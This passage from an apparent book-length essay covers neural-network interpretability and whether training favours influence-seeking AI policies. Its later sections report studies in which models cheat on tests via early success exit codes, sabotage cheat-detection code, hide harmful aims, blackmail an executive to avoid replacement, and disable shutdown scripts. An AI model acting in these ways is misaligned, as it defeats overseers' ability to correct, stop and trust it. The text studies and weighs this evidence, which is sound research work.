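The next layer computes a reading for each feature by multiplying the two outputs by the numbers in that feature's row and adding the results. For a picture that contains only a sofa, the sofa reading is (−0.5)(−0.5) + (0.87)(0.87), or about 1. The whiskers and grass readings are both about −0.5. If the next layer treats negative readings as zero, only the sofa reading remains.

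The researcher who watches neuron 1 sees −0.5 for both sofa and grass, so she cannot tell them apart. There is no sofa neuron for her to find either, because the sofa is represented by a combination of the two neurons. The next layer's weights already contain the right combinations, but she would have to work them out.

This arrangement causes errors when features occur together. If a picture contains whiskers and a sofa, the outputs add up to 0.5 and 0.87, and both features give a reading of about 0.5 instead of 1. If it contains all three features, the outputs cancel and the next layer receives no signal. A network can still work well if features rarely occur together, and there is less interference in larger layers. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, two patterns chosen at random typically overlap by only about 0.03, on a scale where identical patterns overlap by 1. Such a layer could therefore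 represent many more than 1,000 features with little interference between most pairs.

Many researchers now look for these combinations instead of studying single neurons. Gao and colleagues worry that the resulting explanations may partly reflect the researchers' choice of method, because these explanations hide complicated calculations that nobody has fully understood. A later section covers how far such methods have got with large models, including maps of a model's calculations called attribution graphs.

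### Behaviour that no single part explains

Even a complete list of features would not show how they combine. Suppose the classifier detects whiskers and slit-shaped pupils, and outputs "cat" if it finds either. A researcher disables the whisker detector, a procedure called *ablation*, and the accuracy hardly changes. The same happens when she restores it and disables the pupil detector instead. She might conclude that neither detector matters, but with both disabled the classifier could no longer recognise cats.

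Conversely, a sofa detector might push the answer towards "cat" only when there is no lead in the picture. Its effect then depends on another part, and a researcher who tested it only on pictures of dogs on leads would think it did nothing.

Testing combinations of neurons would solve this in principle, but there are too many to test. A network with 1,000 neurons, far fewer than large models have, contains 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three, and any of these might behave differently on different inputs.

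The choice of test inputs also affects what researchers find. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports earlier work in which a standard method for language models picked out noticeably different parts of the network when researchers paraphrased the prompts that defined the behaviour. The model may use different parts for different wordings, or the method may be unstable. Either way, someone who studied only one wording would be too confident in her explanation.

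### The cost of finding a circuit

A *circuit* is a subset of a network's neurons, with the connections between them, that accounts for some behaviour. A natural goal is to find the smallest circuit that gives the same answer as the whole network. A network of 100 neurons has 2^100 subsets, or about 1.3 × 10^30, which is too many to try them all, but many problems of this size can be solved without trying every possibility.

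There is probably no efficient method for finding the smallest circuit that accounts for a network's behaviour. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies this problem for multi-layer perceptrons, which are plain layered networks and also form part of most language models. It proves that the problem is NP-hard even for a single input, so no algorithm can solve every case in a time that grows only as a power of the network's size, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The problem is also hard for shallow networks. Finding a circuit close to the smallest is intractable too, under all the standard kinds of approximation the paper considers.

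A circuit that works for one picture may fail for the next, so ideally a circuit would match the network on every possible input. Such a circuit is even harder to find. Anyone can check a proposed circuit on one picture by running it, but checking it on every picture may require a search through all of them, and there are 2^100 even if each is only a 10-by-10 grid of black and white squares. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why some published circuits looked right on the researchers' data but failed elsewhere.

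They also found some easier problems. One is to find neurons that respond to one given set of pictures but not to another, which only requires running the network and checking which neurons respond. Another is to find a circuit that reproduces the answer, along with at least one neuron whose removal breaks it. If we remove the neurons one by one in any fixed order, the answer starts out right and we can assume it is wrong once they are all gone, so at some point removing a single neuron must change it from right to wrong. We can find such a neuron among a million in about 20 tests by testing the halfway point and repeatedly halving the range.

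However, most of the rest of this circuit may be unnecessary. Some popular automatic methods test components one at a time and delete those whose removal barely changes the behaviour. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that these methods get interesting results because they are good at finding circuits of this kind, which would also explain why the circuits they find often contain unnecessary parts.

These theorems concern the worst case, and a trained network could be easier. People solve many NP-hard problems well enough in practice, and Adolfi and colleagues point out that researchers can apply techniques from the mature field of logical satisfiability solving to the single-input versions. They think the evidence so far is against trained networks being easy in general, but they do not want their results to discourage interpretability research. Finding the smallest circuit is also different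 from explaining the network. A list of 40 neurons explains nothing until someone works out what they do together, and mechanics understand cars without knowing the smallest set of parts that would still drive.

The worst case matters more when someone wants to hide something. Cryptographers have proved that, under standard assumptions, a developer can plant behaviour in certain kinds of model so that no efficient inspection will detect it, even with full access to the weights.

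Developers cannot easily explain the policy from its training log either. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, argue that three properties of training make this difficult. Small differences in the starting weights can grow into large ones. Each update changes the weights used to compute the next, so the effect of one picture depends on everything before it. The course of training also depends heavily on the data. Because these properties are fundamental to how networks learn, Stein and Raidl conclude that some of the opacity may be irreducible. They may be right about how a policy arises, but people may still be able to work out what it computes.

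### Systems that reason better than their overseers

People might understand a system's mechanism completely and still be unable to predict what it will do. IBM's engineers knew how their chess computer Deep Blue worked when it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. It examined enormous numbers of possible sequences of moves and scored the resulting positions by criteria that people had largely specified. But the engineers could not have worked out its moves in their heads, because if they could, they would have been able to beat Kasparov themselves.

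This difficulty comes from the system's ability, so it would remain even if researchers removed every obstacle described above. It is also hard to separate from the system's usefulness, because people want AI systems partly to find solutions they would not have thought of.

Deep Blue's engineers could predict that it would make only legal moves and beat almost everybody, and they did not need to know more. They could also run the program to see what it chose. An agent with network access and a loosely worded task is more worrying. Even if its overseers know for certain that it considers many plans and carries out the one with the highest estimated profit, they may not foresee that plan, and if it is subtle enough, they may not see the harm in it even after reading it. Running a copy in advance helps less than in chess, because the test environment will not respond exactly as customers and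 competitors do.

Better interpretability would only partly help with this. It could show which goal a plan serves or which facts the system relied on, but someone would still have to judge whether the plan was good.

### Searches that return readable programs

So far the hypothesis space has consisted of neural networks. If it instead consists of programs in an ordinary programming language, the search can return a program that people can read.

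In 2023 Google DeepMind's AlphaDev system searched for short sorting routines in assembly code, the elementary instructions that a processor carries out. It found a way to sort three numbers in 17 instructions, one fewer than the best routine DeepMind compared it with. Programmers could see how it saved the instruction. At one stage the older method computes the smallest of three numbers A, B and C. An earlier step has already made sure that B is no larger than C, so computing the smaller of A and B is enough.

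Flint's objection to the sorting network does not apply to this routine. The routine handles exactly three numbers and only compares and moves them, so its behaviour depends only on their order. Anyone can check all 13 possible orders, counting ties. AlphaDev used a neural network to guide its search, and although that network is as opaque as any other, nobody needs to understand it to check the routine.

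FunSearch, also from 2023, had a language model write variations on short Python programs while a separate program scored the results. One problem was to choose as many points as possible from an eight-dimensional grid, with three positions along each axis, so that no three lie on a line. FunSearch found 512 points, up from 496 in the best earlier construction. Because the output was a program rather than just a list of points, the researchers could study how the points were chosen. On a related problem, they noticed a symmetry in the code, restricted the search to solutions with that symmetry, and got better results. This is close to Flint's loop, with the search doing the construction and people doing some of the factorisation.

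AlphaEvolve (2025) applied a similar method to larger programs. One program assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres and, according to DeepMind, recovers on average 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. DeepMind had also tried a neural network trained by reinforcement learning for this task, but chose the program because it performed better and was easier for engineers to understand, debug and predict.

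These cases show that search can return readable results. The programs are readable largely because people designed the language, so the search was assembling parts, such as loops and comparisons, that people already understood. Understandable parts don't guarantee a readable program, as Flint's remark about tangled Python programs suggests, and long programs found by search can be very hard to follow.

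The method also works only on problems that a program of manageable length can solve, and nobody knows whether such a program could tell cats from dogs in photographs.

*Search versus design* reviews the work of Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University who is more optimistic. She argues that people could replace most opaque models with interpretable ones that are about as accurate. For any finite set of data, many models score close to the best possible, and if there are enough of them, some are probably simple. Developers could then take advantage of underspecification by looking for a readable policy among the high-scoring ones. Her examples include short lists of rules that use age and previous offences to predict whether someone will be arrested again. For images, she suggests networks that compare parts of a new picture with parts of known ones, but Flint observes that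 their early layers remain opaque.

Flint also reviews work by Mike Wu and colleagues, who trained networks for medical diagnosis so that a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions, would give nearly the same answers. The tree does not explain how the network works, because the training made the network's outputs resemble a tree's without giving it a tree's structure. In one task the tree agreed with the network on 85 to 90% of cases. In the rest, where a doctor would most want an explanation, the tree misstates the network's decision.

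### Networks with most of their weights removed

Another approach keeps the neural network but simplifies it by setting nearly all its weights to zero. Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, did this with small language models trained on Python code. After each update, the training program kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was not zero. A neuron with only a few connections is less able to take part in many unrelated calculations.

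To test whether this helped, they wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model had to choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping a set level of performance, fixing each removed part at its average value. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller in the sparse models than in ordinary (*dense*) models that predicted code about equally well.

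One task was to close a quotation with the same kind of mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes (such as neurons and the channels they read from) and 9 connections, and the researchers could describe all of it. An early layer computes two numbers for each symbol. One is positive for any quotation mark, and the other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later layer uses the first number to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where it determines the answer. Performance held up when the researchers fixed everything outside the circuit at its average value, but collapsed when they removed only the circuit.

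A second circuit is for closing a list with one bracket, or with two if the list is inside another list. The model marks each opening bracket, averages these marks over all the text so far, and writes two brackets if the average is high enough.

This method has a flaw that one can work out without running the model. If each opening bracket counts as 1 and every other symbol as 0, two opening brackets among 10 symbols average 0.2 and one averages 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. But two opening brackets among 100 symbols average only 0.02, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a simple one. Gao and colleagues tested this and found that the model did make this mistake on long lists, as did dense models of similar ability. A tester who used only short lists would have found nothing wrong, as with Flint's sorting network. Here, people predicted the failure because they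 understood the mechanism.

However, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability. For a given total number of weights, a sparser model is easier to interpret but predicts code less well, though larger models improve this trade-off. Gao and colleagues had not managed to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the models interpretable, and they do not expect the method ever to produce a frontier model. They spent about a day of a researcher's time on each of three circuits, chosen because they looked simple, and understood the third only partly. They hope to build interpretable models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, or to apply the method to narrow but important behaviour in larger models, such as deception. They also concede that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple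 description.

Small circuits for chosen tasks don't show how much of a whole network people can explain. To study this, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, sampled non-zero weights and asked when each one matters. They set a weight to zero, recorded where in a body of text the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places, such as "after a verb of speaking". They then restored the weight only where the rule applied. If the rule is good, this recovers most of the lost performance in those places, while restoring the weight everywhere else recovers little. They also limited each rule to at most half of the text, because a rule that covered everything would pass without explaining anything.

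The table gives the percentage of sampled weights with a rule that passed, first on the text used to write the rule, then on new text, and finally on a stricter test that required reliable results over ten further samples.

| Model | Same text | New text | Ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (from Gao and colleagues) | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
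| Dense, simple stories | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

Sparsity clearly helps, and the two models trained on simple stories are the fairest comparison because they share the same architecture. But even in the best case, about 85% of the non-zero weights had no reliable short description. Among the weights that most affected the sparse models' performance, roughly a quarter had one. These descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, not what it does. The dense models may still have understandable structure despite their near-zero results. If superposition is common, single weights are the wrong parts to look at, as single neurons were in the sofa example.

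### Guiding the search

Flint proposes automating design so that computers produce artifacts together with accurate stories about them. He thinks factorisation is the more mysterious half of the problem, and he does not claim to know how to automate it.

Goodfire, a company founded to develop interpretability tools, wants to use such tools during training. Developers currently train a model, test it, adjust the set-up and train again, which Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* compares to steering by a fogged-up rear-view mirror. The company would rather break each update into parts that people can label and then decide which to keep. For example, a model trained on mathematics problems solved in the style of a pirate will by default get better at mathematics and also start to talk like a pirate. Goodfire wants developers to be able to keep the first change and reject the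 second.

The company says that deleting the part of the gradient that corresponds to pirate speech fails, because the model learns to represent the same thing in another way. It reports that other methods have continued to work in its experiments. One of these, meant to reduce false statements, uses a detector that reads a frozen copy of the model instead of the model in training. These are a company's claims about its own product, and it acknowledges that its techniques so far shape only relatively simple behaviour. What a model's internal parts represent can also change as training continues, so the labels may go out of date.

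Using interpretability this way might also make it less useful as an independent check. If developers train a model until their tools detect no problems, a clean result from the same tools is weaker evidence that the model has none. Goodfire suggests training with one set of techniques and testing with another. This could work if the two sets fail in different ways, but nobody has established that they do.

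### Drugs and other products of trial and error

People have long relied on things they did not understand, so it is fair to ask whether AI is different. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, calls the lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology", in an essay that Tech Policy Press quotes. Grace and colleagues gave a good counterexample, drug development, to a similar claim in their argument about powerful black boxes. Surgeons have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, and researchers still debate how the drugs cause unconsciousness. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, and pharmacologists did not discover its main mechanism until the 1970s. For thousands of years, farmers who did not know about genes bred animals by keeping the offspring they liked, which is search in the loose sense.

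Some other examples are less convincing. Engineers built steam engines long before physicists had a theory of heat, but they knew what the boiler, the piston and the valves were for, so they still had Flint's helpful stories.

Medicine has several safeguards that make up for not knowing how a drug works. The first is the clinical trial. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular side effect, doctors can be about 95% confident that it affects fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients of the same kind. That confidence does not extend to patients unlike those in the trial. Thalidomide seemed safe enough for its makers to sell it as a sedative in the late 1950s, but they had not properly tested it in pregnancy, and it caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. AI developers can test on samples too, but people's uses of a general-purpose system change much faster than human bodies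 do. A language model, unlike a drug, may also detect that it is being tested.

The second safeguard is limiting the dose. Doctors first give a new drug to a few volunteers in small amounts, then increase the amount gradually. Many harmful effects grow with the dose, so mild symptoms often give warning of severe ones. The closest equivalent for an AI system is to limit its users, its permissions and the money it can spend. This reduces the harm the system can do, but it may not give the same warning, because an agent with no access to a company's bank account cannot show what it would do with access.

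The third safeguard is slow release. Doctors prescribe a new drug to more and more patients over months and years, and report bad reactions as they see them. A bad reaction usually harms only the patient who took the drug, and regulators can stop further harm by withdrawing it. Some developers also release models in stages, but a developer can supply the same weights to millions of users in a day, so a flaw can reach all of them at once. Withdrawing the model afterwards does not undo what an agent has already sent, deleted or bought.

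The objection therefore shows that people can safely use something they don't understand if they can limit what it affects while they learn from experience. Where a single failure could kill hundreds of people, they usually ask for more. Flint notes that before approving a new aircraft, the American aviation regulator requires both test results and the manufacturer's description of each subsystem and how it works.

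## Whether search favours policies that seek influence

If opaque policies tend to become powerful, it may be because search tends to return policies that seek influence. A score depends only on what a policy does, so a policy that does the task to gain influence can score as well as one whose goal is the task itself.

### Christiano's selection argument

Christiano made a case for this in *What failure looks like* (2019). His argument has three premises:

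1. Training runs through enormous numbers of policies. If progress continues, some of them will understand the world in detail and adapt their behaviour to achieve particular goals.
2. An influence-seeking policy of this kind would score well, because performing well in training is a good way to gain influence. Developers deploy policies that score well and discard the rest.
3. Many different goals lead to influence-seeking, whereas the goal the developers intended is a narrow target. Influence-seeking may therefore be more common among capable policies than the intended behaviour.

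The cat and dog classifier does not fit the first premise. As far as anyone knows, it represents nothing about training or deployment, so it cannot be labelling pictures correctly in order to get deployed. Language models do have the relevant facts. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, report that an early version of GPT-4 correctly answered 85% of a set of questions on topics such as its own architecture and training. Answering such questions is easier than using the facts to plan, but a policy would need those facts to do what the second premise describes.

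The second premise implies only that influence-seeking policies can score as well as others. Suppose one customer-service agent resolves complaints because that is its goal, and another does so because a good record will earn it wider permissions. If they handle every training case in the same way, they get the same score. The second agent also has to work out why resolving complaints is useful to it, which takes some computation. The argument that search favours influence-seeking policies therefore depends mainly on the third premise.

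Christiano says he doesn't know how often search will find influence-seeking policies. He finds it very plausible that they will appear by default. He thinks it is less likely, but still possible, that they will appear almost every time even if developers try hard to prevent it.

He also notes, as a reason for reassurance, that search modifies successful policies gradually, so it may find one that does roughly the right thing while its policies are still too simple for influence-seeking to earn a good score. But he argues that policies will eventually become sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to score well. If such a policy still has an imperfect grasp of the intended goal, making it slightly more influence-seeking could improve its score as much as correcting that grasp would. Nobody has measured which change training would usually make.

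Selection can also continue after training. Companies that try to grow tend to end up with more of the market than companies that do not, unless something stops them. Christiano expects the same of influence-seeking systems, which could come to dominate a large collection of systems even if they were rare at first. This could happen even if search does not favour them, as long as it produces some that people fail to detect.

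### How a policy learns a different goal

*Risks from Learned Optimization*, by Hubinger and colleagues, explains how a policy that search selected for one objective can pursue another. In the paper's terms, the *base objective* is the score that the search uses, which programmers write. If the trained network itself searches through possible plans, it ranks them by its *mesa-objective*, which is whatever standard training happened to produce that led to good scores.

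Suppose an agent gets a reward for reaching the door of a maze, and every door in training is red. An agent that aims for doors and one that aims for red things will score the same in training. In a maze with a blue door and some red furniture, the agent that aims for red things may go skilfully to the furniture.

More varied mazes would separate those two goals, but sometimes the data already identifies the rewarded goal without affecting which policy is selected. In another of Hubinger and colleagues' examples, pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward comes when the lamp lights up. The delay shows that the reward is for the light, not the button. But a policy that maximises button presses behaves exactly like one that maximises light, so selection by behaviour cannot favour one over the other.

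Substitute goals can also take less computation to pursue. Humans evolved to avoid pain instead of calculating how each injury would affect the spread of their genes. A child who cared only about spreading their genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers the chance of having children twenty years later. Hubinger and colleagues suspect that gradual search will often find the substitute first, because pursuing the real objective also requires the network to represent how the substitute relates to that objective.

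Experiments with small agents have produced mistakes of this kind. Ngo and colleagues describe an experiment in which an agent earned rewards for opening boxes, each of which required a key. Boxes outnumbered keys in training, so collecting another key always helped. When the researchers made keys more plentiful than boxes, the agent kept collecting keys it could not use.

Keys are a resource, but this agent probably was not seeking influence. It had a habit that no longer served any purpose. A policy with the wrong goal does not necessarily seek influence either, as the agent that likes red furniture shows. Expecting such a policy to seek influence requires the further claim that influence is useful for most goals, which philosophers call *instrumental convergence*.

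Maier, Maier and David (2025) also rely on this claim in *Take Goodhart Seriously*. They argue that training never yields a policy that fully satisfies its objective, because networks have limited capacity, data are finite and the search stops before it finds the best weights. That is right, but it applies equally to a classifier that mislabels one dog in a thousand. They expect the errors of capable agents to be worse because strong optimisation favours staying in operation and gaining capabilities, which open up more ways to score highly. Whether strong optimisation does favour these things in practice is disputed.

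### Two measures of power

To test whether influence is useful for most goals, researchers first need a way to measure it. One measure, *empowerment*, is the greatest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry about its later observations:

E_n(s) = max I(actions over the next n steps; observation after n steps)

Here s is the agent's current situation, I is mutual information, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions. If the result of each action is certain, this is the logarithm of the number of different observations the agent can bring about in n steps.

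For example, suppose an agent can turn left or right. Left leads to state W, where it stays forever. Right leads to a hub, from which it can move to X, Y or Z and then stay there. Its empowerment over one step is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, at the hub and log₂ 1, or zero, at W.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, point out that empowerment depends on an arbitrary choice of n, and that in some environments it never settles as n grows. They instead define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Their measure is

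POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

R(s) is the reward for being in state s. V*(s, γ) is the most reward an agent can collect from s onwards when each step's reward counts γ times as much as the previous step's, with γ between 0 and 1. E is the average over a distribution of reward functions, which represent possible goals. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't control where it already is, and the factor in front converts the long-run total into an average per step.

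Suppose the rewards at W, X, Y and Z are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. An agent at W can only collect W's reward, which averages 1/2, so its POWER there is 1/2. At the hub it can choose the largest of three rewards, which averages 3/4, so its POWER there is 3/4.

The agent should turn right, towards the hub, unless W has the highest reward of the four states. Each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so turning right is best with probability 75%. This assumes that the agent doesn't discount later rewards. If it discounts them by a factor of γ per step and the hub gives no reward, the probability falls to 0.75γ, which is 67.5% for γ = 0.9 and 37.5% for γ = 0.5, so the less an agent values later rewards, the less often it should choose the hub.

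Both measures describe what an agent could do from its position. Its policy's influence, as the term has been used so far, also depends on what the policy does there. The example contains only one agent, so it cannot show that an agent with more options leaves other people with fewer. Turner and colleagues say they do not yet formally understand when seeking POWER disempowers others.

### What the theorems establish

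Turner and colleagues' theorems do not require the rewards to be independent or uniform. If the rewards are, say, 10 at W and 3, 2 and 1 at the others, the agent turns left. But in 18 of the 24 ways to arrange these four numbers, the 10 is at X, Y or Z. The theorems' claims about "most" reward functions are based on comparing such rearrangements of any given set of rewards.

One theorem covers agents that maximise their average reward in the long run. Roughly, if the final states reachable through one option include a copy of those reachable through another, then at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour the first option as favour the second. This matters for safety because researchers often model shutdown as a single state that the agent can never leave. In Pac-Man, dying leads to one "game over" screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of other outcomes open. Most reward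 functions therefore favour staying alive, including those unrelated to the usual score.

These results apply to optimal policies in environments with finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe. Turner and colleagues point out that learned policies are rarely optimal and that their theorems do not prove that superintelligent systems would seek power.

Seeking POWER is not always optimal, even in their model. In one example, one position gives access to three final states and another gives direct access to two of them. The first has more POWER (3/4 versus 2/3), but going there is best only a third of the time and is otherwise a detour.

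Measuring power by optimal policies also assumes knowledge that agents may lack. Buying the winning lottery ticket is a possible policy, but it would be odd to say that you have the power to win. Turner and colleagues therefore also define a version of POWER that uses only the policies an agent can find. With random rewards like those above, an agent that acts at random gets 1/2 on average, one that knows how to reach three final states gets 3/4, and one that knows how to reach five gets 5/6. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the results to policies that are close to optimal.

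The larger difficulty with trained networks is that developers do not choose their reward functions at random. A network may also fail to pursue the reward it trained on, as with the red doors. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár assume instead that an agent learns some goal consistent with its training rewards. They prove, under further simplifying assumptions, that it will probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their model is closer to real training, but it still assumes that the agent has a goal and that training does not favour harmless goals. Turner has since warned against treating his theorems as evidence about trained networks.

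### Useful things that are not worth pursuing

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that power would help an agent achieve its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue it. Thorstad's example is that most people could use more money, but few rob banks. Agents have several goals and might not give up their other goals for power. Supporting a prediction of catastrophe requires the still stronger claim that many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

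In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to test a version of the second claim. He imagines a superintelligent agent with desires drawn at random from all possible desires and asks what it would probably choose. In a single choice between two acts, it is equally likely to prefer either. With more options or a series of choices, he finds that the agent tends to prefer acts that leave less to chance, to keep its present desires, and to choose options that allow more choices later.

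The last bias fits the hub example, but it differs from a bias towards survival. Gallow describes an agent that can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which offers the same choice again if it survives. All else being equal, an agent with random desires is more likely to play, since playing can lead to more choices. Getting rid of people might also reduce an agent's choices, because other agents keep presenting it with new decisions. Gallow also warns that "more likely" does not mean "likely". Someone asked for a number up to a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably pick neither.

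Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute even the bias towards keeping one's desires. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, they argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that drops a goal no longer has it and so is not failing to serve it. One could reply that the agent still had the goal when it decided to drop it. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that the whole debate needs a clearer account of what it means to promote a goal.

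Thorstad's most interesting objection concerns how the theorems count states. If we replace shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of connected states in which the agent only counts sheep, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going to Dreamland and staying there. In the example above, if we replace W with ten rooms that differ only in their wallpaper and give each an independent random reward, turning left is best ten times in thirteen.

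If all ten rooms always have the same reward, the hub is again best three times in four, and one could argue that a sensible agent would value the rooms equally. But this result depends on which states the agent regards as alike, and we can't know that without knowing something about its goals.

Tarsney (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, a partial defence of instrumental convergence. He finds some truth in the thesis but thinks it may predict little, because we cannot always rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its goals. He thinks it predicts more for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. That fits the examples, since an agent that could do almost anything would have the means to pursue almost any goal. The thesis is less informative about agents with limited access, such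 as a customer-service agent with a few passwords.

### Counting policies

In his third premise, Christiano compares the many goals that lead to influence-seeking with the few that match the intended one. Belrose and Pope criticised this kind of reasoning in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They mainly criticised an argument, discussed by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, that more goals would lead a model to feign good behaviour in training than to behave well sincerely.

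They object that, by the same reasoning, neural networks should fail on new data. Nearly all the functions that fit a network's training examples give patternless outputs on other inputs, as with Mingard and colleagues' small networks, but real networks often do well on new inputs. The number of policies of each kind is therefore a poor guide to which kind search will return.

Hubinger replied that Belrose and Pope should have counted settings of the weights instead of functions. That count favours simple functions, so it gives the right prediction about new data. An argument that search favours influence-seeking policies could also count settings of the weights.

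This makes counting defensible in principle, but it also rules out the easy way to support the third premise. We can list many goals that make influence useful without knowing how many settings of the weights produce each one. Hubinger and colleagues argue that some substitute goal will usually be simpler than the intended one, since there are so many substitutes. But the simplest substitute might be something like "go to red things", which gives an agent in a maze little use for influence.

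Belrose and Pope also doubt that networks contain a goal that training could set to one thing or another. They think it more accurate to say that a network learns many behaviours, which we may choose to summarise as a goal. Ngo and colleagues make this partly testable by defining what it means for a policy to plan towards a goal. The policy must represent possible outcomes and the actions that would lead to them, and consistently use both to bring about outcomes of a certain kind. They cite networks that represent the state of a game of Capture the Flag, and others that seem to plan routes through unfamiliar places. They think the extent to which existing policies plan in this sense is an open question.

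### Models that learned to cheat

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether training can make a model seek influence when nothing in the training rewards it. They taught a pretrained language model ways to cheat on programming tests, either through specially written documents or in its instructions. One trick is to end the test program early with the exit code that signals success. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training, chosen because these tricks worked on them.

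The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also began to misbehave on tests unrelated to programming scores. When the researchers asked about its goals, in about half of its answers its reasoning included a plan to hide harmful aims behind a friendly reply. When they asked it to help write software for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. The sabotage would have made similar models harder to catch, so it at least resembles an attempt to keep influence.

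A further test suggests that this misbehaviour had a different cause from the one Christiano's argument proposes. The researchers repeated the training with an added instruction saying that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated on more than 99% of tasks, but the other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90%. If the model had misbehaved in these other ways because that helped it score well, one added sentence should not have made so much difference. The researchers suggest that the model had learned from its pretraining text to associate cheating with other bad conduct, and that the instruction broke the association.

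So rewarding one behaviour in training can apparently also produce influence-seeking, even if influence doesn't improve the score. It is less clear how often this happens in ordinary training, because the researchers supplied the tricks and chose tasks that were easy to cheat on.

A smaller experiment had a similar result without reinforcement learning. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models to imitate over a thousand examples of harmless cheating, such as writing a poor poem that satisfies a careless grading rule. GPT-4.1 then cheated on other tasks, and it sometimes tried to avoid shutdown or described wanting to rule as a dictator. The model only imitated examples, so no search over its own behaviour could have selected these responses for their usefulness.

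A policy can also gain access to other systems only because the access helps it score well. This is roughly how the evaluation group METR interpreted the motives of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

### Blackmail and shutdown

Other researchers have looked for influence-seeking in models that were already trained. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave 16 models from several companies control of an email account at a fictional firm. In one scenario, the model read that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The model behaved safely when it faced neither replacement nor a conflict with its assigned goal.

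These rates are high, and some of the models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail would protect their position. But the researchers had designed the scenario so that blackmail was one of very few ways to avoid replacement. The result shows that the models can identify a way to stop a threat and will sometimes use it, but not how often they would look for one in ordinary work. It also doesn't show whether the tendency came from reinforcement learning or from the many stories about threatened machines in their pretraining text.

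In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) of Palisade Research tested models in a simpler situation. They had models solve basic mathematics problems on a computer and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Several models, including Grok 4 and GPT-5, sometimes disabled the shutdown script so that they could finish, even under some instructions to allow the shutdown. In the most extreme case, a model interfered 97% of the time.

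Two researchers at Google DeepMind, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, thought the models might have interfered simply because the instructions didn't make clear which one took priority. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), they repeated an early version of the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, adding an instruction that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems. Both models then stopped interfering. In these cases the models seem to have interfered because the script would have kept them from completing their task. The Palisade researchers later tried clearer instructions on more models and found that these reduced interference but did not always eliminate it.

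An agent that disables a shutdown script to finish its task is still a problem for the person trying to stop it. But this behaviour is weak evidence that search has produced a general drive for influence, because such a drive should persist after someone clarifies which of two instructions takes priority.

### Experiments that found little influence-seeking

In *Evaluating and Understanding Scheming Propensity in LLM Agents*, Hopman, Elstner and colleagues (2026) looked for influence-seeking under more realistic conditions. They gave agents ordinary work that included opportunities to preserve themselves, acquire resources or protect their goals in secret. They varied how much an agent stood to gain and how strongly its instructions encouraged it to act independently. The agents hardly ever took these opportunities, even when they had a lot to gain, and the researchers found it unlikely that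 the agents held back because they had recognised a test.

Instructions can greatly change how often a model shows influence-seeking behaviour. In *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, Jakub Hoscilowicz (2026) used test prompts with an added passage that encouraged or discouraged behaviour such as avoiding shutdown and self-copying. A 30-billion-weight version of Qwen3 showed such behaviour in 81.69% of cases with the encouraging passage and 2.82% with the discouraging one. The weights were the same in both cases, so neither figure alone measures the tendencies that search produced in the model.

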